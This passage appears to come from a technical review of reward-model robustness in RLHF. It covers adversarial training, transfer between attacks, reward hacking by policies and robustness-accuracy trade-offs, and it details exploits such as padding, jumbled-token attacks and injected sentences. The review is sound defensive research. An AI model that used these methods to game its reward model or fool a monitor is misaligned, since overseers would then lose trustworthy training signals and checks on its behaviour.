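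One training example is enough for more than 99.9% accuracy on new data. But an attacker who can shift each of the 10,000 features by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, can reduce accuracy almost to zero, because shifts in the harmful direction add up. Accuracy under attack rises to a little over half with five training examples and above 99% with ten. With 100 million features and ten times the noise, one example is still enough for accurate classification without an attack, but reaching half accuracy under attack takes about 500. Theorists proved in 2018 that in settings like this one, no learning method avoids the growing gap between the numbers of examples needed with and without an attack.

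The same reasoning suggests how a reward model can be both accurate and exploitable. It may add up many weak cues, such as length, tone, headings and certain phrases, whose errors roughly cancel in ordinary responses, but a policy can push all the cues upward together. More ordinary preference pairs would help only slowly, as Aouad and colleagues found. Targeted data may help faster, since adversarial pairs show the reward model which cues a policy can push.

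In 2020, researchers found that adversarially trained classifiers overfit more than ordinary ones. With long training, their accuracy under attack kept rising on the training images but fell on new ones, and stopping early avoided most of the decline. For reward models, this suggests holding back some of the adversary's responses and stopping training when accuracy on them peaks. Bukharin and colleagues saw a similar decline in policy quality when they used more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs per round, but they were adding data rather than training longer on the same data, so the cause may be different.

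### Larger models and more computation

Carlini reports that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 barely improved in the four years after 2020, despite thousands of papers on the problem. Language models may be a better guide to reward models, which usually start as language models. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) describes tests on text classifiers built from Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The tasks included spotting spam and harmful responses. Attackers could add tokens only at the end of the text, chosen either at random or with the help of gradients.

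Increasing model size alone did not improve robustness consistently. On spam, attack success fell from about 90% to 10% as size increased roughly a thousandfold across the full range, but other tasks showed little trend. Using more computation for the attack raised its success much more predictably than increasing model size lowered it.

Adversarial training worked better than making the classifier larger. The researchers attacked the classifier, mixed the successful attacks with ordinary data, fine-tuned on the mixture and repeated. Without the ordinary data, the classifier lost its ability to do its original task, as Pathmanathan and Huang's reward model did when they continued training it on new pairs alone. Doubling the computation used for adversarial training roughly doubled the computation an attacker needed for the same success rate, but the defense still took orders of magnitude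 more computation than the attack.

The protection carried over to a stronger version of the same attack. When the attacker inserted tokens in the middle of the text instead of at the end, the protection mostly disappeared in small models but lasted better in larger ones. This is more encouraging than the results on images, and it suggests that larger reward models should get more general protection from the same adversarial pairs. The sizes of these effects probably won't be the same for reward models, though, because a trained policy writes fluent text, not strings of odd tokens.

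### Where policies differ from attackers

Reward models have a harder task than image classifiers. Attacks on image classifiers must stay within the limit S, which keeps the correct label known. If no pixel moves by more than 8 levels, a picture of a cat still shows a cat. A policy can write anything, so nobody can list the changes a reward model has to withstand. Gleave and colleagues' essay reports no effective defense against unrestricted attacks outside toy problems.

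A response's true quality is also harder to establish than the content of a photograph. Human annotators and language-model judges, for instance, disagreed widely about how many of Adv-RM's attacks had worked. Without an agreed answer, a developer can't be sure that an attack succeeded or that a new training pair is correct. Carlini considers this the bigger obstacle for language models. He says he can check an image defense in two days, but nobody knows how to do the same for a language model's defense. He adds that text may still be easier to defend because an attacker has far fewer possible inputs to search.

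Other differences favor the reward model. Someone attacking an image classifier typically has the network's weights and designs a separate change for each image. Athalye and colleagues used up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent per image. A policy receives only scores for the responses it writes, and it uses one set of weights for all prompts, so it tends to find exploits that work on many prompts. Shang and colleagues showed that errors on very rare responses may never affect the policy.

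The KL penalty limits the policy further, and its effect has an exact formula. Let e(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates a response y. The largest average overestimate that any policy could reach, after subtracting the KL penalty, is

β × log(average of e^(e(y)/β) over the starting policy's responses)

Suppose the reward model scores every response correctly except those that use one exploit, and it overrates those by 5 points. The starting policy uses the exploit in 1 in 10,000 responses.

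| KL penalty weight β | Largest overestimate after the penalty |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 |
| Close to 0 | 5 |

When β is very large, only the average error matters, as it does for preference accuracy. When β is close to zero, only the worst response matters, as in Mądry and colleagues' objective. Ordinary policy training lies between the two, so results on image classifiers should predict how reward models behave best when β is low and training is long.

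The developer also controls the policy's training, and can stop it, collect new labels on the policy's responses and retrain the reward model. The reward model therefore has to resist exploitation only until the next update, whereas a deployed classifier has to withstand attackers who choose when and how to attack.

### Reward learning as a game against the policy

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, put the policy itself in the attacker's role. They study simulators, learned models of an environment in which a developer trains a policy before using it in the real world. Their objective is

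min over simulators of max over policies of | true value of the policy − its value in the simulator |

The simulator only needs to be accurate where some policy could exploit an error. This is presented as a general approach to exploited proxies, with reward hacking in RLHF as one application.

They analyze the game in rounds. In each round, an adversary picks a policy, and the developer picks a simulator using what earlier rounds revealed. The simulator then incurs a loss for its errors in the situations that the policy reaches in the real world. They prove that the average gap in value shrinks towards zero if the best fixed simulator is accurate and the total loss of the developer's simulators stays close enough to that of the best fixed one. They also prove that finding the worst policy is a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at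 each step. Adv-RM's adversary is similarly trained on the gap between two reward models.

On continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for policies, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best real-world performance. These experiments did not involve preference data or language models.

The objective would be too strict if applied unchanged to a reward model. It would penalize a constant added to every score, which is harmless in ordinary policy training. The absolute value also penalizes underrating a response as heavily as overrating it, though a policy exploits only overrating. A version for reward models would have to compare differences in value between policies. It would also need reliable labels for each new policy's responses, because the theorem compares the simulator with the real world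 in every round.

### The dispute over vulnerable helper models

Gleave and colleagues distinguish a main system, which acts in the world, from helper models that train or check it. A reward model is a helper. They rate the risk of exploitation as high in RLHF because the main system's training objective gives it a direct incentive to exploit the reward model. The main disagreement about their essay was whether developers can keep relabeling fast enough.

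The essay's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any current machine learning system that solves a nontrivial task. One example was KataGo, a superhuman Go program. An adversary trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo beat it in 97% of games. The essay counted adversarial robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve it before AI transforms the economy, 45% that they would do so afterward and 35% that they never would.

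Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied in the online discussion that ordinary RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model. When a policy finds an exploit, people label the bad responses and the reward model improves. The reward model only has to be right about responses the current policy is likely to write, and each new batch of labels allows a little more optimization. In his view, poor robustness means training needs more human labels, and the number of extra labels needed has been falling as models grow.

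Gleave largely accepted this description for RLHF with repeated human feedback, but expected it to require much more labeling. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 separate exploits. If each round of labels fixes only the exploit that the policy found, training needs 1,000 rounds. If each round also fixes half of the remaining exploits, ten rounds are enough. Gleave thought the first case more plausible, since other systems had remained vulnerable after explicit adversarial training. He also expected that superhuman tasks would require much more reinforcement learning, and that people would be unable to label responses quickly enough or to judge them at all.

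They also disagreed about the consequences of exploitation. Greenblatt thought that a policy that exploits its reward model would usually just be less useful, and that developers would have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behavior even briefly might create tendencies that later training would teach the policy to hide. He suggested returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each update of the reward model, so that it wouldn't keep what it had learned from the flawed version. The number of extra labels this required would measure how much extra work poor robustness causes.

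Experiments on reward models partly support each side. Adv-RM's adversary stopped succeeding after two rounds, far fewer than Gleave's argument would suggest, but the experiment covered only one kind of attack. After Baldo and colleagues repaired their counseling reward model, the policy found mostly different exploits. Both experiments used automated labels, so they don't measure how many human labels a developer would need.

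Later statements shifted the disagreement but did not end it. A researcher who had worked on Redwood's own robustness project agreed with Greenblatt that robustness is not very important where a single mistake does little harm. The researcher thought it was mainly useful for protecting the weaker models that monitor a more powerful one for dangerous actions, where one successful attack could be enough to cause serious harm. In his 2024 talk, Gleave said that attackers still had a large advantage, but that adversarial training was a practical step the largest developers should take. In FAR.AI's tests in July 2026, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

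## Does closing one exploit close others?

Greenblatt and Gleave's dispute depends on how many exploits each repair of a reward model removes. Researchers can study this by testing whether a reward model made robust to one attack also resists others.

Robustness transfers from attack A to attack B if a reward model trained to resist A is also harder to fool with B than the same model without that training. To measure transfer, researchers train several copies of one reward model, each against a different attack, and then run every attack on every copy. (Bukharin and colleagues measured something else when they found that attacks on one reward model mostly failed on others.)

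### Training against one attack and testing with another

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran this test on reward models and on two kinds of search-engine model, retrievers (which find passages) and rerankers (which sort them). Their reward models started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and faced four attacks:

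- String edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's own gradients to choose replacement tokens that should raise the score.
- Language-model swaps replace words with others that a second language model finds plausible in context.
- Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages.

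For the edits and swaps, the researchers took 100 RewardBench 2 prompts, each with one good response and three bad ones that every model had initially ranked correctly. They modified each bad response over up to 512 steps, trying 256 variants at each step and continuing from the best. An attack succeeded if the bad response ended up scoring higher than the good one. To test the unrelated sentences, they inserted them into the good responses and counted any rise in score as a success.

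To train against string edits, gradient-guided swaps or injected sentences, they altered each training response y once to get ỹ, and added a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

w × max(0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y))²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 0.5, an edit that raises a score from 2 to 2.5 adds 0.125 to the loss, and one that lowers it to 1 adds nothing. Applying the penalty requires knowing that the edit doesn't improve y, but not how good y is.

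Embedding perturbation adapts a method that Mądry and colleagues developed for images. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The attack shifts these numbers by at most a distance ε in the direction that raises the loss. Training then minimizes the sum of the losses on the original pair and the shifted pair. Paraphrase training adds Wu and colleagues' consistency term, multiplied by w. The term penalizes a fall in score as much as a rise.

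The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against reward models trained at medium strength. The average number of steps is in parentheses, with failed attacks counted as 512 steps.

| Trained against | String edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Injected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
| String edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 |
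| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 |
| Injected sentences | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 |
| Combination | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

Training against string edits gave some protection against gradient-guided swaps, and vice versa. At the highest strength, training against gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of string edits to 30.3%, about the same as the 29.7% from training against string edits.

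Training on injected sentences was the only method that nearly eliminated injection. It also made the reward model harder to fool with edits, raising the average number of steps needed from 98 to 163. In rerankers, the same training slightly raised the success rate of string edits, from 94.2% to 96.2%, so a defense that carries over to other attacks in one kind of model may not do so in another.

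Tamber and colleagues left paraphrase training out of the combination because it added little robustness in any of their models and made some rerankers easier to attack. This result is compatible with the findings of Wu and colleagues, who tested rewordings and other fixed changes instead of searching for the most damaging edit. Tamber and colleagues also used a very light penalty. Their medium strength was the weight with the lowest loss on held-out data, about 0.001 for paraphrases. Wu and colleagues used a weight of 10, though with a different base loss. A heavier penalty might have transferred better.

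The combined method perturbs the embedding of every token and applies one other randomly chosen alteration to each response. At medium strength, it matched or beat each method used alone on string edits, gradient-guided swaps and injected sentences. But it trains on versions of all three, so these results mainly show that training on one small alteration protects against a long search of the same type. The language-model swaps were the only attack it had not trained on, and they still succeeded 97% of the time, although they took 83 steps instead of 49.

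Some of those successes may not be reward model errors. In one of the paper's examples, the attack starts from instructions for building a racial slur generator and rewrites the later steps until the text warns that racist content is illegal. A reward model could reasonably score that version higher than the original.

Success rates also depend on how long the attacker searches. With a small search, string edits fooled a retriever trained against them 9% of the time, compared with 72% for one without that training. With a larger search, the rates were 78% and almost 100%. The number of search steps an attack needs is therefore a better guide to robustness than its success rate.

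Tamber and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies on ordinary reward models and on reward models trained with the combination. With the lighter of two KL penalties, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained on the second kind of reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other policy in 43%. The policies trained on the second kind also stayed closer to the starting policy. Tamber and colleagues compared the policies only after one pass through the prompts, so the results don't show whether quality would have declined later.

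### Retraining on the exploits a policy found

Baldo and colleagues repaired a reward model for counseling and then trained a new policy on it, with no restriction on what the policy could write. A language model had listed 20 undesirable habits that the original reward model appeared to reward, and a judge had marked each training response that showed any of them.

The new preference pairs came from these responses. In each pair, the preferred response showed none of the 20 habits and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model, while the rejected response to the same prompt showed at least one habit. The retraining data combined about 15,000 new pairs with roughly 30,000 original ones. The reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after.

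The new policy also hacked the retrained reward model. Its score on the counseling benchmark rose and then fell, while its score from the reward model kept climbing. In a run that also used the evolving penalties, the language model listed 15 habits, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20.

The lists overlap more than this suggests. Both include asking several questions at once and restating the client's words before asking a question, and each appears twice in the new list under different titles. Long explanations of clinical reasoning and questions that offer a menu of answers also recur. At least six of the 15 new entries are therefore close to old ones, so the retraining did not fully close even the exploits it targeted. These habits may have become rarer, but the new list doesn't include frequencies.

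Other entries are new, such as extremely short replies like "Night." Many of the original habits involve padding, so the new pairs probably taught the reward model to prefer shorter replies, perhaps too strongly.

The choice of preferred responses could also have preserved exploits. A response that showed none of the 20 listed habits but exploited the original reward model in another way would score highly, so it could enter the new data as a preferred response.

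The experiment also lacks a baseline for how much two such lists differ when the reward model stays the same. The closest comparison is a run that kept the original reward model and trained the policy on conversations of several turns. That run produced 13 habits, which only partly overlap with the original 20. Some of the difference after retraining could therefore come from the conditions of the run or from the language model that writes the list.

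### How a repair promotes the next exploit

A policy can adopt a new exploit even after a perfect repair. Suppose that exploits A, B and C each make up 0.1% of the starting policy's responses and score 5, 4 and 3 points above ordinary responses. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.5, the formula for the best policy gives the following shares of its output.

| Reward model | Exploit A | Exploit B | Exploit C | Other responses |
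|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| A closed | 0% | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| A and B closed | 0% | 0% | 29% | 71% |

Closing A raises B's share from 11% to 68%, although B's score hasn't changed. The total share of exploits still falls from 96% to 77%, and closing B as well lowers it to 29%. Someone who compared only the most common exploits would miss this drop and conclude that the policy had moved to a new exploit and the repair had achieved nothing. A list of habits like Baldo and colleagues' isn't enough to distinguish this progress from a repair that merely replaces one exploit with another.

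Fixing one exploit can also encourage a behavior that wasn't a problem before. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score. The responses became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty, so ordinary reward hacking doesn't explain them. The penalty may have directly rewarded leaving out caveats, since they add length.

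This experiment changed the reward, not the reward model's training. However, Lamparth and colleagues also prove more generally that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether a repair removed a bias or shifted the policy to another one, even if the test uses the true reward. The difference appears only in what the policy writes after training on the repaired reward. They surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to show which had happened.

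### Text that isn't language

Zhang and colleagues searched for exploits much further from ordinary writing. Their method, TOMPA, trains an attacking language model by reinforcement learning. Before the reward model scores the attacker's output, a fixed rule replaces each token with another. This turns fluent sentences into a jumble of word fragments, code and several languages, and the attacker learns which jumbles score highly. The attacker needs only the scores, not the reward model's weights.

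The target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2. The jumbled text averaged 33.6 or 43.8 points, depending on the replacement rule, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. At least 97% of the attacker's responses outscored GPT-5's. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to nonsense in general. The attack also worked on a reward model built on Qwen.

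An ordinary policy would probably never write such text, partly because of the KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues switched off for the search. Suppose the starting policy gives each of the 2,048 tokens in a jumbled response a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always wrote that response would have a KL divergence of about 14,100 nats from the starting policy. The response scores at most 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, so the penalty outweighs this lead if β is above about 0.002.

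Some experiments use a much smaller β. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets it to 0.0001, which would reduce the penalty to 1.4 points on this scale. Repetitive text is also more probable than the example assumes, because language models tend to continue a repetition once it has started.

The larger obstacle is finding the text, because a normal policy almost never writes long jumbles. TOMPA avoids this because its rule turns even the attacker's first fluent responses into jumbles. Without the rule, the policy would have to write garbled text that scores worse than its normal answers before it reached the kind that scores well. When Zhang and colleagues cut the successful responses to 1,792 tokens, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7. Short nonsense would therefore have scored too low for training to build on.

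Milder nonsense appears in normal training. Early in Baldo and colleagues' story-writing run, their language model flagged high-scoring stories that contained stray foreign characters and malformed words. Bukharin and colleagues' adversary also found a reward model that rewarded gibberish inside long answers. A policy could plausibly learn to put fragments of nonsense into readable answers, which is a more realistic risk than TOMPA's output. Zhang and colleagues propose, as future work, training reward models on TOMPA's text, but it is unclear whether this would help with the milder fragments.

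### Why the attack tests and the retraining test disagree

Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that training on a mixture of attacks gives fairly broad protection, while Baldo and colleagues' results suggest that a policy can still exploit a repaired reward model in many other ways. Several differences in study design could explain the discrepancy.

The attackers in the transfer study could make only certain kinds of changes to an existing bad response, and most of those kinds also appeared in training. The counseling policy, by contrast, could write anything and needed to find only one weakness the repair had missed.

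The flaws were also of different kinds. A typo or an unrelated sentence practically never improves a response, so it makes sense to penalize any rise in score it causes. Asking two questions in one reply or opening with "Okay" does harm mainly when repeated across many replies, which a single preference pair doesn't show. Better preference pairs may therefore never fully fix this second kind of exploit.

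The training data also differed. Tamber and colleagues created new alterations throughout training and chose the gradient-guided ones to raise the current reward model's score. Baldo and colleagues retrained once, on responses a policy had written for the old reward model.

Finally, the studies set different standards for success. Baldo and colleagues treated any decline on the benchmark as reward hacking, while Tamber and colleagues looked for an improvement over an ordinary reward model. A repair that only delays hacking would therefore fail Baldo's standard but pass Tamber's.

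Experiments with repeated repairs support this middle possibility. Wolf and colleagues retrained small reward models four times. Each time, they added a 7-billion-parameter gold model's preferences between the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, but the gains diminished after the third round and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the newest. Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each time was reliable, while policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The reliability of restarting fits Gleave's suggestion of returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint.

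A repair may also stop working when policies train for longer than they did during the repair. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired reward functions came close to the best possible performance in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. But the glucose policy's performance deteriorated when it was trained for much longer than during the repair.

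Methods that target no particular exploit have the same problem. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested InfoRM, RRM and WARM on a bias that came with higher-quality responses. Under PPO, the share of biased responses rose to 59% with InfoRM, 67% with RRM and nearly 100% with WARM.

Some exploits seem to share a cause. Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to game code tests also became more sycophantic, although its training did not reward sycophancy. Their detectors gave some protection across types of exploit. The evidence suggests closing one exploit often weakens similar ones, but there is little reason to expect it to close unrelated ones.

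#### An experiment that could settle the question

A useful first step would be to swap the tests, running Tamber and colleagues' attacks on the retrained counseling reward model and training a counseling policy for longer on a reward model trained with their combination. A fuller experiment would do the following:

1. Train several policies on one reward model and group the exploits they find into families, such as padding, flattery and formulaic questions.
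2. Repair copies of the reward model, leaving a different family out of each repair. Give a control copy the same number of ordinary preference pairs from the same policies.
3. Train new policies on every copy, and on the unrepaired model, with several random seeds and the same β and number of steps.
4. Measure how often each family appears, including exploits on nobody's list, and when quality starts to fall according to people or judges that had no part in the repair.
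5. Repeat the repair for several rounds, using new responses each time.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair with at least two different starting policies, which would show whether the result depends on what one policy happens to write.

The unrepaired runs would show how much the lists of exploits vary by chance, a baseline the counseling experiment lacked. If robustness transfers, the family left out of a repair should become rarer than in the control, and quality should start declining later with each round. If the policy merely switches exploits, the left-out family should become more common and the total share of exploits should barely change. The number of rounds needed before quality stops falling would also give a direct estimate of what Greenblatt and Gleave could only guess.

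## What robustness costs in accuracy

Training a reward model to resist exploits can make it worse at ranking ordinary responses. Wu and colleagues point out that a robustness figure means little without a measure of quality. A reward model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly robust to paraphrasing but useless for ranking responses.

People use "trade-off between robustness and accuracy" to mean two things. The stronger claim is that, for some tasks, no model can have both the highest accuracy on ordinary inputs and the highest accuracy under attack, however much data it is trained on. The weaker claim is that such a model exists, but robust training on a limited dataset produces a less accurate one, a problem that more data can fix.

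### The classical argument

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard argument for the stronger claim. It constructs a task in which each example belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature matches the class in, say, 95% of examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. Each of many weak features equals the class times a small number, plus random noise.

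Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.25 for class +1 and −0.25 for class −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature predicts the class only 60% of the time. The sum of the features has a mean of ±25 and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is right 99.4% of the time. Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.5. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, keeps its sign. But the attacker can move each weak feature's mean from 0.25 to −0.25 for class +1, and the reverse for class −1, which makes the sign of the sum wrong 99.4% of the time.

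| Classifier uses | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Only the weak features | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| The best combination of both | 99.8% | 2.7% |

No cleverer classifier escapes. An attacked example of class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that look like class −1. Without an attack, that combination occurs only when the example belongs to class −1 and its strong feature is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy has to get at least four fifths of those cases right, so it must trust the weak features over the strong one. Under attack the same combination makes up 95% of examples, and the classifier gets at least four fifths of them wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved the general rule. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error is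 δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

p / (1 − p) × δ

which is 19% for p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01. More training data wouldn't help, because the attacker can reverse everything the weak features reveal.

### The same argument for response length

Length can be a weak feature in preference data. Suppose a reward model can judge the substance of 60% of pairs, and agrees with the annotators on 90% of those. In the other 40%, it can't determine which response is better, but annotators chose the longer one 70% of the time. A model that ignores length guesses on these pairs, so its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. A model that picks the longer response on these pairs reaches 82%.

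An attacker who pads the rejected response in every pair lowers the second model's accuracy to 54%, because that model then gets every tie wrong. The model that ignores length stays at 74%. Making the reward model robust to padding therefore lowers its measured accuracy by 8 points, and no amount of data from the same annotators would recover them. Padding is also easier than the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' construction, since only the KL penalty and the maximum response length limit how much text a policy may add.

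### Conflicts that more data can remove

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding correctly labeled perturbed examples to the training data can raise a model's error on unperturbed inputs, even when the ideal model is both accurate and robust.

Training on a correctly labeled adversarial example can make a reward model less accurate on ordinary responses. As an invented example, suppose an informal tone has no effect on quality and each factual error lowers quality by 2, but the existing data contain no information about either effect, so the model starts with a weight of 0 on both. An adversary then supplies a response that is one unit more informal than a good answer and contains one error, with the correct label that it is 2 points worse. The smallest pair of weights that fits this label is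 −1 for informality and −1 for errors. The model now scores the adversary's response correctly, but if informality has a variance of 10 among ordinary responses and the number of errors has a variance of 1, the mean squared error on those responses rises from 4 to 11. Adding an informal example with no errors would fix the weights at 0 and −2, and the model would then score both the adversary's response and ordinary responses correctly.

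Such a conflict may partly explain why too many adversarial pairs made Adv-RM's policies worse. Raghunathan and colleagues analyzed a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary model labels a large pool of unlabeled examples, and the robust model trains on those labels as well as on the perturbed data. They proved that, in a linear setting, this lowers the error under attack without raising the ordinary error. A version for reward models would train on exploits while preserving the ordinary model's score gaps on a large sample of everyday responses. It would also preserve any bias in those gaps, so it can't resolve the length example.

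Later results on language models are mixed. Tamber and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that training on perturbed embeddings improved both robustness and performance in some language models but often made chat models somewhat less capable. Their own experiments on models that score text mostly showed improvements in both, since many of their methods lowered the loss on ordinary held-out data.

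### Measured changes in accuracy

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ordinary reward models and of robust versions built by each method. The rows use different base models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Crome's RewardBench row is for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that scores each answer separately, and the change is computed before rounding.

| Method | Test | Ordinary | Robust | Change (points) |
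|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | RewardBench | 83.3 | 84.0 | +0.7 |
| REFORM | Held-out BeaverTails pairs | 68.8 | 67.0 | −1.8 |
| RRM | RewardBench | 80.6 | 84.2 | +3.6 |
| Crome | RewardBench | 79.1 | 85.5 | +6.3 |
| Crome | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 74.0 | −0.6 |
| Consistency under paraphrase | RewardBench Chat Hard, unaltered | 70.6 | 66.4 | −4.2 |
| InfoRM | RewardBench, four base models | | | +1.2 to +3.8 |
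| GRM | Held-out Unified-Feedback pairs | 72.1 | 73.2 | +1.1 |
| Retraining on counseling exploits | Held-out counseling pairs | 78.5 | 78.6 | +0.1 |
| Combined attacks, medium strength | RewardBench 2 and PPE, average | 66.9 | 67.8 | +0.9 |
| Combined attacks, high strength | RewardBench 2 and PPE, average | 66.9 | 67.1 | +0.2 |
| HARVE | Untargeted flaws in RewardHackBench, eight models | 79.9 | 80.9 | +1.0 |

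Most of the changes in accuracy are gains, and several of the losses are small enough to be chance. But the evidence may make these methods look better than they are, for two reasons. Papers on new methods rarely feature a version that lost a lot of accuracy. And the effect of sum-to-zero regularization on accuracy is unclear, because Hong, Lee and colleagues compare their best model with other groups' reward models, not with the same model trained without the penalty.

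Averages also hide losses in single categories. Bukharin and colleagues found that Adv-RM raised accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category from 61.2% to 64.0% and on reasoning from 89.4% to 90.7%, while safety barely changed and ordinary Chat fell from 97.2% to 96.1%. The Chat category has 358 pairs, so the fall is only four pairs, too few to mean anything on its own. But RRM also lost 1.3 points on Chat. In Srivastava and colleagues' results for Crome, Chat accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points in all six combinations of base model and design, although the overall average rose by about 5 points or more each time.

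The trade-off argument may explain this. RewardBench's Chat pairs mostly pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and the strong model's answer is often more polished. A reward model that relies less on polish would get a few of these easy pairs wrong but score higher on Chat Hard, where the more polished answer tends to be the worse one. Nobody seems to have checked whether the lost Chat pairs are ones where the better answer is more polished.

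#### Costs in HARVE's edits

HARVE subtracts α times the component of the reward head along the hacking directions, so an experimenter can adjust the strength of the repair by changing α. Setting α = 1 removes the component completely, and above 1 the edited model penalizes what it used to reward.

Liu, Bo and colleagues varied α from 0 to 3 for each of their eight reward models and plotted accuracy on RewardHackBench against accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench. Accuracy on RewardHackBench generally rose at first, but large values of α lowered accuracy on one benchmark or the other. The best α was above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50. That is a little worrying for policy training, because if dropping caveats now lowers the score, adding unnecessary ones may raise it, and a policy could exploit that instead.

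HARVE reduced accuracy on untargeted flaws for three of the eight models, by 0.4, 1.6 and 1.9 points, although the paper states that it improved accuracy for all eight. Some losses in single domains of RM-Bench were larger. The 3-billion-parameter GRM model's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on hard chat pairs but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on hard math pairs. The smallest Skywork model lost 7 points on code. The researchers also considered RM-Bench when choosing α, so the average gain of 5.3 points there is not an independent test. About half of that average gain comes from one model, which gained 20.7 points.

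### How accuracy changes with the strength of training

Tamber and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models against each attack at three strengths. The pattern is clearest for string edits, such as swapped characters and deleted words. The weight multiplies the penalty for letting an edit raise the score, and the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs.

| Penalty weight | Held-out loss | Average benchmark accuracy | String-edit attacks that succeeded |
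|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.184 | 63.3% | 93.3% |
| 1/128 | 0.176 | 62.7% | 87.3% |
| 1/2 | 0.174 | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| 32 | 0.182 | 63.6% | 29.7% |

Light training lowered the held-out loss, probably because the altered responses acted as extra data and reduced overfitting. Heavy training lost nearly all of that improvement but further cut the attack's success rate by more than half. Benchmark accuracy stayed within a point throughout.

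The table can't show the strength at which the robustness methods raise held-out loss above the ordinary model's, because Tamber and colleagues chose only strengths that kept it below that level. They did not apply this rule to a high-strength combination of four methods. In the 8-billion-parameter reward models they used for policy training, held-out loss was 0.157 for the ordinary model, 0.154 for the medium-strength combination and 0.158 for the high-strength one.

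The medium and strong versions produced policies of about the same quality. With the lighter KL penalty, the policy trained on the strong version narrowly beat the one trained on the ordinary reward model. With the heavier penalty, it won 45.8% of comparisons and lost 38.9%. Both differences were statistically significant.

The reward model with the worst held-out loss trained a better policy than the ordinary reward model. This is the most direct evidence that a robust reward model can be worth having even when it looks slightly worse on the usual test. But the difference in loss was tiny. Losses of 0.157 and 0.158 both correspond to giving the annotators' choice a typical probability of about 85%, and the strong version was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on the two loss-independent benchmarks combined, at 67.1% against 66.9%. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny increase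 in loss did no harm, but not whether a policy would still benefit if robust training lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points.

Extra preference data does not seem to make a reward model robust by itself. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork reward models that had trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they knew, had no adversarial training. String edits fooled the 1-billion-parameter version in 86.0% of attempts, the 3-billion version in 57.3% and the 8-billion version in 84.0%. The largest model was the easiest to influence with unrelated sentences.

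### Choosing checkpoints by accuracy

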